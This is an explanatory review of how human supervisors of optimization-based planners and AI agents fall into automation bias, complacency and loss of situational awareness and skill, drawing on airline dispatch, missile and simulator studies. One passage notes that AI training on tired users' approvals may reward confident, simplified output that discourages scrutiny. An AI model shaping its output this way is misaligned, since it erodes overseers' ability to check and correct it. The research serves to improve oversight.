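# Automation bias, complacency and loss of situational awareness in people who supervise optimization-based planning

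## What it means to supervise a planner that optimizes

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes when necessary, without operating it by hand. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed the idea for space flight. Radio signals can take minutes or hours to reach a distant spacecraft, so nobody on the ground can steer it from moment to moment. Sheridan's solution was to divide control between the ground crew and onboard computers, according to *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army review of automation in air defense. Aircraft cockpits and missile batteries later came to work in much the same way.

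An optimization-based planner is software that searches for the best-scoring plan that breaks no stated rule. Its supervisor is the person who approves, changes or rejects that plan. At Alaska Airlines, which operates roughly 1,500 flights a day, dispatchers (the ground staff who plan each flight) have used Flyways, a program that suggests routes, since 2021. WLRN's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) reports that the maker of Flyways also works with Delta, United and the US Army and Air Force, and holds an $875 million contract from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to build SMART, a national system. The FAA's *SMART One Pager* describes software that predicts traffic conflicts before flights depart and updates its planning recommendations through the day. Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026) reports that by November 2026 SMART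 covered all 22 of the country's en route centers, which handle aircraft between airports, despite earlier concerns in Congress about testing and oversight.

Researchers worry that supervisors may follow a recommendation instead of weighing the evidence (automation bias), check too little (complacency), lose track of what is happening (loss of situational awareness), or forget how to plan for themselves (skill degradation). Researchers disagree about how often these problems occur with planners and whether the person, the software or the working conditions cause them.

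### The supervisor's cycle

The supervisor repeatedly sets goals and limits, receives a plan, judges it, and then approves, amends or rejects it. Time's *Travel Is Coming Back* describes one such judgment. Brad Ward, a dispatcher with 21 years' experience, had settled on a route from Oklahoma City to Seattle when a red box on the screen alerted him that Flyways had found an alternative. A storm cell near Oklahoma City was likely to grow around takeoff, and the airspace north of Amarillo was about to close for military exercises. Within seconds, Ward agreed that the new route was safer and more efficient.

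Sheridan gives the human supervisor five functions: planning, teaching the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from experience. As late as 2005, Hawley and colleagues wrote that planning and creative thinking were rarely automated. An optimization-based planner takes over much of the planning and leaves the supervisor to choose the goals and judge the result.

What a supervisor can do with a proposed plan depends on the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task, from gathering information to acting, the machine does. Sheridan's ten-step scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone. At step four the computer suggests one action, at step five it carries out the suggestion if the operator approves, and at step six it acts unless the operator vetoes in time. Flyways is near step four, since the dispatcher remains free to file another route. *Why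 This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) studies automated collision avoidance on a ship at step five. The supervisor either approves the proposed maneuver or takes over and steers by hand. The Patriot missile system in its automatic mode is at step six. *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a survey of military supervisory work by Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, reports that Patriot operators have about 15 seconds to reject an engagement.

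### How a planner works

Every planner of this type has the same few parts. Decision variables stand for the choices open to it, such as which aircraft flies which route. Constraints are conditions on plans. A plan may never break a hard constraint, and may break a soft one at a cost. The objective function is the formula that gives each plan its score, usually a weighted sum of costs. For a flight it might read

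score = w₁ × fuel + w₂ × time + w₃ × turbulence,

where the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ fix how much each item counts. The planner then looks for the plan with the lowest score among those that satisfy all the hard constraints.

*Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) describes a working satellite scheduler. Customers order pictures of places on Earth, and the scheduler decides which satellite pass will take each picture and when the satellite will send down the data. Its hard constraints include a limit on onboard storage and a rule that a satellite cannot use two passes that overlap in time. Its objective function adds up the value of the scheduled orders, giving more weight to higher priorities, and subtracts penalties for cloud, delay and the use of ground stations. (Other schedulers minimize cost instead of maximizing value, which is equivalent with the sign reversed.) A cloudy forecast lowers a pass's score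 as a soft penalty, but a forecast above a fixed threshold removes the pass before the search begins.

The search is the hard part because there can be too many plans for a computer to score one at a time. A van with 20 stops, for example, can visit them in about 2.4 quintillion orders. Problems of this family are in general NP-hard, as Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues note in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Some planners rule out whole groups of plans by proving that none of them can be the best. Others return a good plan when time runs out. Jose and colleagues' ship planner keeps its problem small by trying only a limited set of changes to the ship's speed and course. It predicts where each change would lead, adds up seven costs for each and returns the one with the lowest sum. It repeats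 the calculation every five seconds.

The planner's "best" plan can still be a bad one, because it is best only by one formula, under the stated rules, among the plans the search covered, and only if the inputs are right.

### Two routes past a storm

Suppose that a flight has to get past two storms. Route A passes between them and route B goes round. The planner's scores, in arbitrary units, look like this:

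| | Fuel | Time | Turbulence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A (between the storms) | 66 | 24 | 10 | 100 |
| Route B (around them) | 74 | 30 | 4 | 108 |

According to the forecast, the gap between the storms will stay open. A planner that treats the forecast as certain returns route A, because 100 is less than 108.

Now suppose the gap closes one time in ten, and an aircraft that finds it closed has to turn back and go round, which adds 150 to the score. Route A's average score is then 100 + 0.1 × 150 = 115, or 7 more than route B's. Nothing in the planner's output shows this, because the planner leaves out the chance that the forecast is wrong. Its arithmetic is correct, its search found the lowest score, and route A breaks no rule.

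The supervisor does not need an exact figure for that chance. Route A saves 8 if the gap holds, but a closed gap adds 150, so route B is better if the probability of closing exceeds 8/150, or about 5.3 percent. A dispatcher who knows that storms of this sort often merge could quickly make that judgment, provided they knew the planner had left out the risk of the gap closing.

Supervisors learn little from experience here because route A is in fact cheaper nine times in ten. A supervisor who approves it on ten such days has about one chance in three of never seeing the gap close.

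Airline dispatchers face similar decisions. Flyways, Alaska Airlines' AI route planner, may propose a route straight into what looks like a dangerous storm because it predicts the storm will be gone by the time the aircraft arrives, and the dispatcher may prefer to stay clear. Kahn describes this case in *Alaska Airlines pioneers A.I. to plan flight routes, saving fuel and time* (2021) and reports that dispatchers accepted only about a third of the suggested routes during the airline's trial. They rejected some of the others because the FAA prefers certain routes and may turn down alternatives even if they are more efficient.

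### Three kinds of opacity

Opacity is the supervisor's inability to see which assumptions the planner used, which alternatives it rejected or which trade-offs it made. These are separate problems, and a display that fixes one may not fix the others.

A hidden assumption is a belief that the designers or the data have built into the calculation, such as that the storm forecast is certain. For simplicity, Jose and colleagues' simulation gives the planner perfect knowledge of where other ships are. That is harmless in an experiment, but at sea the same assumption could make a close pass look safer than it is. Flyways relied on a subtler assumption when a government website listing restricted airspace went offline. It planned around the areas that were usually closed at those hours. Time reports this as a success, which it probably was, but unless the screen marked the difference, a dispatcher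 could not have told a confirmed closure from a guess.

Hidden search concerns plans the supervisor never sees. Suppose a route C waits on the ground until the storms have moved off and then flies direct, at a cost of 103 and with no gap to worry about. That is lower than A's true average of 115 and B's 108. If all the planner's candidates leave on time, the planner never scores route C, and a supervisor who sees only route A cannot tell whether C lost or was never considered. The ship planner has a similar limit, since each of its candidates holds one change of speed and course, which rules out a two-stage maneuver. In Khan's scheduler, a cloud threshold of 20 percent would exclude a valuable picture with a forecast of 21 percent before the scheduler weighed its value against the risk.

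The weights contain hidden trade-offs. With the current weights, route A wins by 8. If turbulence counted double, A would still win, by 110 to 112. If it counted triple, the scores would be 120 and 116, and the planner would return route B. Someone chose the turbulence weight, perhaps years ago and for other flights, and a supervisor cannot see that choice in route A's score of 100. Khan's scheduler multiplies the value of an order by 1 + α(P − 1), where P is the order's priority level and operators can tune α. An order of priority 3 counts double at α = 0.5 and five times at α = 2. Khan argues that operators who cannot see how such decisions are made cannot verify that the scheduler follows the mission's priorities.

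The storm example shows why the distinction matters for design. Showing route B beside route A would reveal some of the search but make matters worse, because the supervisor would see A ahead by 8. Breaking the scores into fuel, time and turbulence would show the trade-offs, but not the possibility that the gap closes. The supervisor needs to be told that the planner treated the forecast as certain, or to see a second score for route A with the gap closed. Jose and colleagues, following the engineer Mica Endsley, separate transparency (showing what the system perceives and is doing) from explainability (making clear the objectives and reasoning behind it). A planner could do well on transparency by displaying the full weather map and still leave the supervisor unaware that it gave no weight to the map being wrong.

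Showing supervisors everything can also cause problems. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for assigning missiles to missions. One gave military users detailed information with little filtering, and they generally agreed that it caused too much work. The other showed the same information graphically and used a search algorithm to narrow the options, but users felt that it lacked the detail they needed to understand the problem fully. Lera-Leri and colleagues observe that researchers have paid much less attention to explaining optimization-based recommendations than to explaining machine learning, so designers have less research to guide them.

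Opacity matters most when a planner is brittle, meaning that it tends to fail in situations its designers did not model. Cummings and colleagues list brittleness among the known hazards of high automation, particularly near the limits of the conditions a system was built for. A brittle planner still returns a plan with a score when the situation is outside its model, and a score of 100 then looks the same as it does on an ordinary day.

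### Why a plan is harder to check than an alarm

An engine fire alarm indicates one thing, that there is a fire. The crew can check the temperature gauge or look out of the window, and everyone soon knows whether there was one. A plan differs from an alarm in ways that make the supervisor's job harder.

A plan has many parts that depend on one another. A schedule for 30 vehicles may contain one bad assignment among hundreds of sound ones, and reassigning that vehicle may disrupt several others. The supervisor can check some properties piece by piece, such as whether a route crosses closed airspace or a vehicle has enough fuel. But to judge whether a better plan exists, the supervisor has to search for one, which is the planner's task.

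There may also be no known right answer. Two competent dispatchers can disagree about route A because they differ on how much a rough ride matters. Flying the route does not settle the question, since the outcome also depends on luck. If the dispatcher rejects the route, nobody learns what would have happened on it.

Judging a plan properly may take as long as making one. Popular Science's *This change shaved 5.3 minutes off flight times* reports an Alaska Airlines manager's estimate that a person would need 30 to 40 minutes to devise one of the software's custom routes. Ward's decision took seconds. A dispatcher cannot do part of the calculation at all, because Flyways estimates the position of every other aircraft in the sky that day, which Kahn's source at the airline compared to solving nine Rubik's Cubes at once. Dispatchers can test the plan against what they know about weather and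 airspace, but must take the rest on trust. How much trust is sensible depends on how often the planner is wrong and how serious its errors are, and the supervisor may have no good estimate of either.

### Four effects and how researchers measure them

**Automation bias** is relying on an automated recommendation instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as when the supervisor approves route A although a pilot has just reported that the gap is narrowing. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not point it out. For example, the military might close airspace across route B after the planner's last update, and the supervisor might send a flight that way without reading the notice on their other screen.

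Cummings and colleagues see automation bias in the 1995 crash of American Airlines flight 965 near Cali, Colombia. Running late, the crew accepted an unfamiliar approach. The captain typed the first letter of the next waypoint into the flight management computer and selected the first name listed, which was for a point 132 miles away. The aircraft turned east. The crew realized something was wrong and turned back manually, but by then there were mountains in their path.

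The usual test is to plant bad plans among good ones and count how many of the bad ones participants accept. Experimenters have done this with pilots replanning flights. The count means little by itself, since people also make bad plans unaided. A fair experiment therefore includes a group that works on the same problems without the planner. It also records how many good plans each group rejects, because a supervisor who rejects everything will never make a commission error. Acceptance rates from daily operations are weaker evidence still. Alaska Airlines expected its dispatchers to accept more of Flyways' suggestions as they grew used to the software. Such a rise alone would not show whether they had learned when the software was right or had stopped checking its suggestions.

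**Complacency** means monitoring an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. Experimenters measure it through checking behavior, such as whether supervisors open the weather data before approving a route, how long they study it, and where they look. Counting acceptances alone would not distinguish a supervisor who approves a bad route after misjudging the forecast from one who approves it without opening the forecast. The definition is difficult to apply because a researcher has to say how much checking would have been right, and some researchers dispute whether the concept is sound partly for that reason.

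A widely used review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of where people direct their attention. It finds that complacency occurs mainly when other manual tasks compete for that attention, and that both effects occur in experts as well as novices. Either term would fit a supervisor who approves route A without opening the forecast.

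**Situational awareness** has three levels in Endsley's account: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. A dispatcher at the first level sees two storms on the radar. At the second, the dispatcher understands that route A depends on the gap between them, and at the third expects the gap to close before the aircraft arrives. Planners affect the third level most directly. The head of the company behind Flyways told an interviewer that its users had worked from static displays for 10 or 20 years and now make decisions using "a predictive picture", WLRN reports. The screen now shows dispatchers predictions they used to make themselves, which may sharpen their awareness or replace it.

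To measure awareness, experimenters often stop a simulation without warning, blank the screens and ask questions such as where flight 12 is or which aircraft will reach the storm first. They compare the answers with the true state of the simulation. The best-known version is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Cummings and colleagues note that the interruptions may disturb the task and that people who expect questions may behave differently from people at work. They think the common alternative, asking participants to rate their own awareness, is worse, because such ratings reflect how people judge themselves more than what they know. They add that researchers still debate how closely awareness tracks performance, so a low score on the questions does not by itself prove that the supervisor would have approved a bad plan.

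**Skill degradation** is the loss, through lack of practice, of the ability to do a task by hand. Researchers test for it by taking the planner away and comparing supervisors' manual plans after a period of automated work with their own earlier plans, and preferably also with those of colleagues who planned by hand throughout. A supervisor who takes over in the middle of a crisis may plan badly because they have lost track of the aircraft, even if their skill is intact. Giving supervisors a fresh problem and time to study it lets researchers distinguish lost skill from lost awareness.

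The comparison should also account for how Alaska's dispatchers worked before Flyways. According to Kahn, they mostly chose from a short menu of routes worked out in advance, because anything else took too long. If one of these dispatchers cannot devise a custom route after five years with the planner, the planner may not be the cause. The test should measure the skill they used to practice, which was picking the right route from the menu for the day's wind and weather.

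## The case that automated planning weakens the people who supervise it

Some researchers hold that automation bias, complacency, lost awareness and fading skill make one another worse. They argue that long experience with a good automated planner leaves supervisors less able to catch its bad plans, even if they were capable and conscientious planners when they started. The argument dates from the early 1980s, when it concerned automated industrial plants, and its proponents now apply it to AI agents.

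### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of this case. Bainbridge argued that designers of automated plants may regard the operators as unreliable, yet leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The operators have to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, and automation makes people worse at both.

Taking over from the automation requires practice. Experienced operators bring a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, whereas inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may perform like a beginner, even though something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling. Taking over also requires knowing what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift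 to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to step in suddenly doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge concluded that a person who monitors a computer's decisions "has been given an impossible task." The computer can decide faster than a person, weigh more factors and apply more exact criteria, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But if a company installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear whose judgment should prevail when the two differ. Bainbridge also cited boredom, since even highly motivated people cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. That argument fits planners much less well, because a dispatcher receives one proposal after another.

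Bainbridge also considered computers that only give advice, as most automated planners do. People who follow advice react more slowly than people who work out what to do themselves, and they get no practice in thinking the problem through. The best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely intervene. Bainbridge reported a worry that the first generation of automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never acquire.

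The paper is mostly argument. Its evidence that control skills fade is a comparison of experienced and inexperienced operators, which shows that practice matters but not how quickly a trained person loses the skill.

### How a good planner could weaken its supervisor

In the earlier example, a dispatcher's planner proposes route A, between two storms. A dispatcher planning by hand would have to compare routes, and would learn in the process that A depends on the gap staying open. A dispatcher who is given a finished plan doesn't have to compare routes, and so loses that chance to learn it. Cummings and Guerlain describe this loss in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, using a diagram shaped like a ladder. One side goes up from an alert through the facts, the constraints and the likely consequences to a choice, and the other goes down to the actions that carry it out. A computer's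 recommendation lets a person cross between the sides without climbing every rung, so they may miss something important that the skipped steps would have revealed.

The dispatcher then turns to other flights, and an airline that finds its dispatchers planning faster may give them more flights to plan. By the time the dispatcher looks at the weather for this flight, route A is already on the screen, and the task has changed from finding the best route to finding something wrong with A. A report that the gap has narrowed slightly might have led the dispatcher to choose route B if the two were still being compared, but it may not seem enough to overturn the plan that the software scored best. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) calls this anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their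 own.

Supervisors check even less as the planner improves. Suppose a check takes five minutes and one plan in ten is bad. A supervisor who checks every plan finds a fault, on average, for every 50 minutes of checking. If the planner improves until only one plan in a hundred is bad, finding a fault takes more than eight hours. Checking comes to feel pointless, although the remaining faults may be just as serious as the old ones.

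Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loosen their control as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it act without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions. The share passes 40 percent by about 750 sessions, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. However, experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in roughly 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may be watching less carefully, or they may have switched from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

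Finally, lack of practice makes checking harder. Bainbridge notes that people recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and that they develop a working understanding of a process only by acting on it and seeing the results. A dispatcher who no longer compares routes will take longer to check one and will notice less. That gives the dispatcher another reason to accept the planner's choice, which further reduces practice.

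Checking a plan takes more effort when the planner's reasoning is hidden. A dispatcher who cannot see that the planner treated the forecast as certain has to work this out from the route itself. Bainbridge saw the same difficulty in industrial plants, where operators who disagree with a computer cannot trace its reasoning back to the point of disagreement. Bainbridge suggested having the computer decide by methods, and at a speed, that the operator could follow, even if that made it less efficient. A planner that searches millions of routes finds one with a better score, but by a method the dispatcher cannot follow.

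A deadline limits how much the supervisor can check. If a proper check takes ten minutes and the flight needs a route in two, even a diligent dispatcher must either trust the planner or reject its plan without a good reason. Deadlines also make planner failures worse, because a supervisor who has not been following the situation needs time to catch up before planning anything.

### Why attention links complacency and automation bias

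Researchers long studied complacency and automation bias separately, but in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey traced both to attention.

The overlap between complacency and automation bias is easiest to see in omission errors. When a dispatcher misses an airspace closure because the planner displayed no warning, a researcher studying complacency would record too little monitoring, and one studying automation bias would record the same mistake as an omission error.

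Researchers had treated commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, as a decision bias, a flaw in how people weigh evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey add that attention also matters. A dispatcher might never look at the evidence against route A, or might read it and give it too little weight. The two failures call for different remedies, since a more prominent weather display could help with the first but might do nothing for the second.

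In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, complacency and automation bias both result from an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation. For a dispatcher, the relevant factors might include how much they trust software, how many other flights they are handling and how often the planner has been right. The interaction changes over time, so the same dispatcher might study every route on a quiet morning but barely glance at the routes when storms disrupt the schedule and the forecast is least certain.

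The model suggests that some obvious policies will disappoint. Parasuraman and Manzey found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that this bias affects teams as well as individuals. If that is right, an airline could not solve the problem by hiring experienced dispatchers, telling them to be careful and requiring a second signature.

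### An experiment with gauges and false prompts

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding experiments in 1999. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, sets out the design and results. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. When the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone, they had to press the right button. There were 100 such events in all.

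Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
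| Events missed, of the 6 at which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | (no instructions) |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent. Those with the aid also followed 65 percent of its wrong instructions. They made these errors even though they underrated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent.

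Blind faith is thus a poor explanation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) lists the researchers' possible explanations, including that people save mental effort, try less hard when they share a task and feel less responsible for the result. A questionnaire gives the last idea some support. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But they answered after the flights, so some may have been rationalizing their mistakes.

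The aid also improved the overall score. With it, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events it handled properly and about 6 fewer on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would do more harm than good only if it failed on more than about one event in five. This calculation weights every event equally. A supervisor would weight them differently if the planner saved a little fuel each day but once sent an aircraft into a closing gap.

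Skitka's team then tested remedies with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Adding a partner made no difference to either kind of error, and neither did telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions or showing the word "Verify" beside each one. Students who learned about the two kinds of error beforehand followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but their omission errors did not fall. Parasuraman and Manzey are right that training does not prevent automation bias if "prevent" means "eliminate", but this training cut commission errors by about a third.

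Professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. Five other indicators could have shown them that the message was false. Afterwards they said that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

Pressing a button when a gauge turns red is much simpler than judging an optimizer's plan. The students could check each instruction at a glance against evidence that was never wrong, and each event had one right answer. People who hold the pessimistic view can argue that anyone who skips a check lasting a second will certainly skip one lasting half an hour. But the students had little at stake, and they also had to attend to a joystick. A dispatcher who treats each route as a separate decision, and who shares legal responsibility for the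 flight, may behave differently.

### An experiment with missiles

Cummings and Guerlain ran an experiment much closer to the supervisor's task. They were helping to design controls for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. When a new target appears, someone has to choose which missile to divert, and the researchers wanted to know whether a computer should recommend one. Mary Cummings later used the experiment in a 2004 paper on automation bias in time-critical decisions.

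Sixty-four engineering students took part after about 90 minutes of training and a qualifying quiz. Each solved two problems on paper, one with a recommendation and one without. A table listed the missiles and targets, and the time left to redirect each missile that could reach the new target. In the version with recommendations, circles on the page showed how a formula ranked three candidates. The formula combined the time to impact, the priorities of missile and target, and how long the missile could circle while waiting. For half the students, an intelligence report contained information that the formula left out and that made its first-ranked candidate the wrong one.

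Students decided faster with the recommendation (p < 0.001). They were no more accurate overall (p = 0.222), and those who received a wrong recommendation chose the wrong missile more often than those who received a correct one (p = 0.024). The researchers decided that in the next prototype the computer should find the missiles that could reach a target, and the operator should choose among them without a recommendation.

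This is the problem of route A, since the supervisor knows a fact that the formula leaves out, but it is simpler than real planning. The students chose among three candidates, all visible in one table, whereas a real plan may have hundreds of connected parts and alternatives that the supervisor never sees.

The result also does not show that wrong recommendations misled the students who received them. Those students had an extra report to take into account, so their problem may have been harder. Ruling this out would require a comparison with unaided students who had the same report, which Cummings and Guerlain do not give. They acknowledge that their test does not establish cause and effect. Each student also had only two problems, too few to show whether people check less as they get used to good advice.

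### The argument applied to AI agents

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in many steps, choosing its own actions and often asking its user to approve them. Mitchell and colleagues believe that agents make Bainbridge's problem worse, a position they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer." Users have to judge the safety of each step while pursuing their own goals, and the agent produces more material than anyone can read. After enough requests for permission, users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue.

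Some of the evidence for this case comes from *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), which reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers. The developers settled for efficient rather than perfect supervision. Some took an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, or accepted code as correct because it had passed its tests. Passing tests, like satisfying a planner's constraints, shows that a solution is allowed but not that it is good.

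These interviews show people taking shortcuts, but showing that their skills had declined would require following the same people over time. Twelve of the 17 interviewees also worked at the same company as the researchers. Dhanorkar and colleagues found developers who set limits before an agent started and worked out the plan with it, so at least some supervisors still plan when they hand over the execution.

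Mitchell and colleagues describe a danger that Bainbridge did not foresee. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and simplified plans, which make the next user even less likely to look closely. Most optimization-based planners would avoid this problem, because people set the objective function and an approval does not change it. But if a company adjusted the weights to get more plans accepted, the planner could start to favor routes that look safe on the screen.

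One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a result for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent's user must authorize actions and keep track of a plan while it runs. A planner like Flyways falls between the two because it proposes a route and then waits, but its proposal is much harder to evaluate than a web page.

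Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and displays would help, but they don't expect these to solve the problem, as others do. They argue that using an explanation takes the same judgment that disuse weakens, and that supervisors can anchor on the explanation itself. They therefore also want changes to the work, such as having supervisors record their own view before they see the machine's output, do the task unaided at regular intervals and face planted errors that test whether they are still checking. They have not tested these measures on supervisors of agents, and they concede that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance.

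### What the view predicts

If this account is correct, supervisors should accept more bad plans as deadlines shorten. People who plan by hand also do worse when hurried, so the test is whether supervisors get worse faster. Supervisors should also know less about the situation than people who plan by hand, especially about what will happen next, even though the automated planner has given them more time to study it. When the automated planner fails, they should recover more slowly and produce worse plans than colleagues who planned by hand throughout. Part of that deficit should remain even when they have a new problem and plenty of time, and that part should grow with the months they have spent approving plans.

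The most distinctive prediction is that people supervise a planner less well as it becomes more reliable. Even if this is true, the more reliable planner could still be safer. Suppose an older planner produces ten bad plans in a hundred and its alert supervisor catches seven, so three reach the aircraft. If a newer planner produces two in a hundred and its supervisor catches neither, only two reach the aircraft. Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad those two plans are and on what happens when the planner stops working.

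## The case that relying on a good planner is usually reasonable

Other researchers argue that a supervisor who checks a good planner only lightly is often making sensible use of limited attention. A dispatcher with 20 flights to plan cannot examine every route as closely as the software's worst route would deserve, and checking sound routes leaves less time for flights with real problems. On this view, people consider light checking efficient until something goes wrong, and only then call it complacency.

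### Why a missed fault does not prove complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argue in *Attention and complacency* (2000) that even a person who divides attention perfectly will miss some faults, because anyone who watches several things at once has to look away from each of them most of the time. To show that a supervisor was complacent, a researcher has to show that the supervisor checked less than the best possible strategy required. Moray and Inagaki also object that to call behavior complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the cause may be poor system design (quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance).

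Suppose a dispatcher has ten minutes to approve ten routes and spends five minutes on each of the two that cross bad weather. One of the other eight has a fault that a one-minute check would have revealed. The dispatcher did not know which of the eight to check, and spending a minute on each would have left only two minutes for the two routes in bad weather. An investigator who looks only at the faulty route would see the skipped check as neglect.

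Whether someone notices a fault depends on more than how often they look. SKYbrary's *Complacency* (2024), an entry in an online encyclopedia of aviation safety, points out that it also matters how faint the signal is and how much evidence the person needs before acting. A dispatcher might read every weather update and still not think a slight narrowing of the gap justifies changing the route.

Inferring complacency from an error is also somewhat circular, as Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) observe in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, because the error is what complacency should explain. Eye tracking partly avoids this problem by providing evidence about checking itself. Merritt and colleagues cite experiments in which people who missed automation failures had looked at the automated display less than people who caught them, but this doesn't establish that they looked too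 little. Their own survey of 475 online workers has the same weakness. It asked how often respondents would monitor automation in imagined situations of varying risk and counted less monitoring as more complacency, though less monitoring may have been the better answer in some of those situations.

In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard. They measured how efficiently participants in a flight simulation divided their attention, then worked out the most efficient strategy. In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, yet participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently, so they were not dividing their attention ideally. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should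 have made it less efficient.

### The dispute over "folk models"

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, questioned whether complacency is a scientific concept. They called it a folk model, an everyday idea that sounds like an explanation, and raised three objections to such ideas.

A folk model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts that someone could measure. SKYbrary lists terms that writers have equated with complacency, including overconfidence, self-satisfaction and a low index of suspicion, but none of them describes how a dispatcher comes to miss a closed airspace.

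Dekker and Hollnagel also argued that nobody can prove a folk model wrong. When a dispatcher misses the closure, an investigator can blame complacency if the check was brief and loss of situational awareness if it was long. Finally, people apply folk models to situations the models were never meant to cover. Aerossurance reports that British rail investigators found "complacency and over familiarity" in 75 percent of accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005, a share so large that the label gives little help in explaining any one case.

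A near miss in 2015 involved a team of track workers near Doncaster who walked back from a job while trains were running, came to no harm, and did the same again after lunch. The whole team later agreed that complacency had played a part. Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose work Aerossurance describes, would ask instead whether they had failed to see the risk or had seen it and accepted it. That distinction might make for a more useful account, because information could correct a failure to see the risk, but a decision to accept it might call for different rules or incentives.

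Questions of this kind are close to what Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to do, which was to infer states of mind less and describe performance more. For a planner, that would mean recording which displays a dispatcher opened, for how long, and what the dispatcher changed as a result.

In a 2008 reply, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concepts of situational awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, citing many experiments on each. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behavior, physiology and questions, and can distinguish them from performance. In the freeze-and-ask method, for example, researchers ask the questions before anything has gone wrong, so they don't have to infer poor awareness from an accident. If people who answered badly coped with surprises as well as everyone else, that would be evidence against the concept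 of situational awareness.

The reply holds for situational awareness in the laboratory, but it gives less support to complacency, which is not one of the three ideas it defends. A researcher can measure how much a dispatcher trusts the planner without learning whether the planner deserves that trust or how much checking would have been right. Dekker and Hollnagel showed that complacency is a poor explanation of an accident, but they did not show that the behavior doesn't exist. Skitka's students who had the aid missed far more of the unannounced events than those without it, and that difference needs an explanation whether or not we call it complacency.

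Researchers have since accepted part of the criticism. Merritt and colleagues report that definitions of complacency now generally require that a person monitor at less than an optimal or normative rate. The argument over awareness has continued. In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker argued that Parasuraman and Manzey's model is circular, and *Broken components versus broken systems* answered that whole systems, not individual people, lose awareness. On that account, a dispatcher who leaves the forecast to the planner has lost nothing as long as the planner passes on what matters in time. In *The ironies of human factors*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) object to treating people as components of work systems at all.

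### When checking pays

If complacency means checking too little, someone has to work out how much is enough. Let p be the chance that a plan is bad, L the loss a bad plan causes and c the cost of each second's delay. Suppose that t seconds of checking finds a fault with probability 1 − e^(−t/60). The first minute then finds 63 percent of faults, and the second finds 63 percent of those that remain. The expected cost of checking for t seconds is

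cost = pL × e^(−t/60) + ct,

where the first term is the loss from faults the supervisor misses and the second is the delay. The supervisor should stop when another second would cost as much as it saves, which happens at

t = 60 × ln(pL / 60c).

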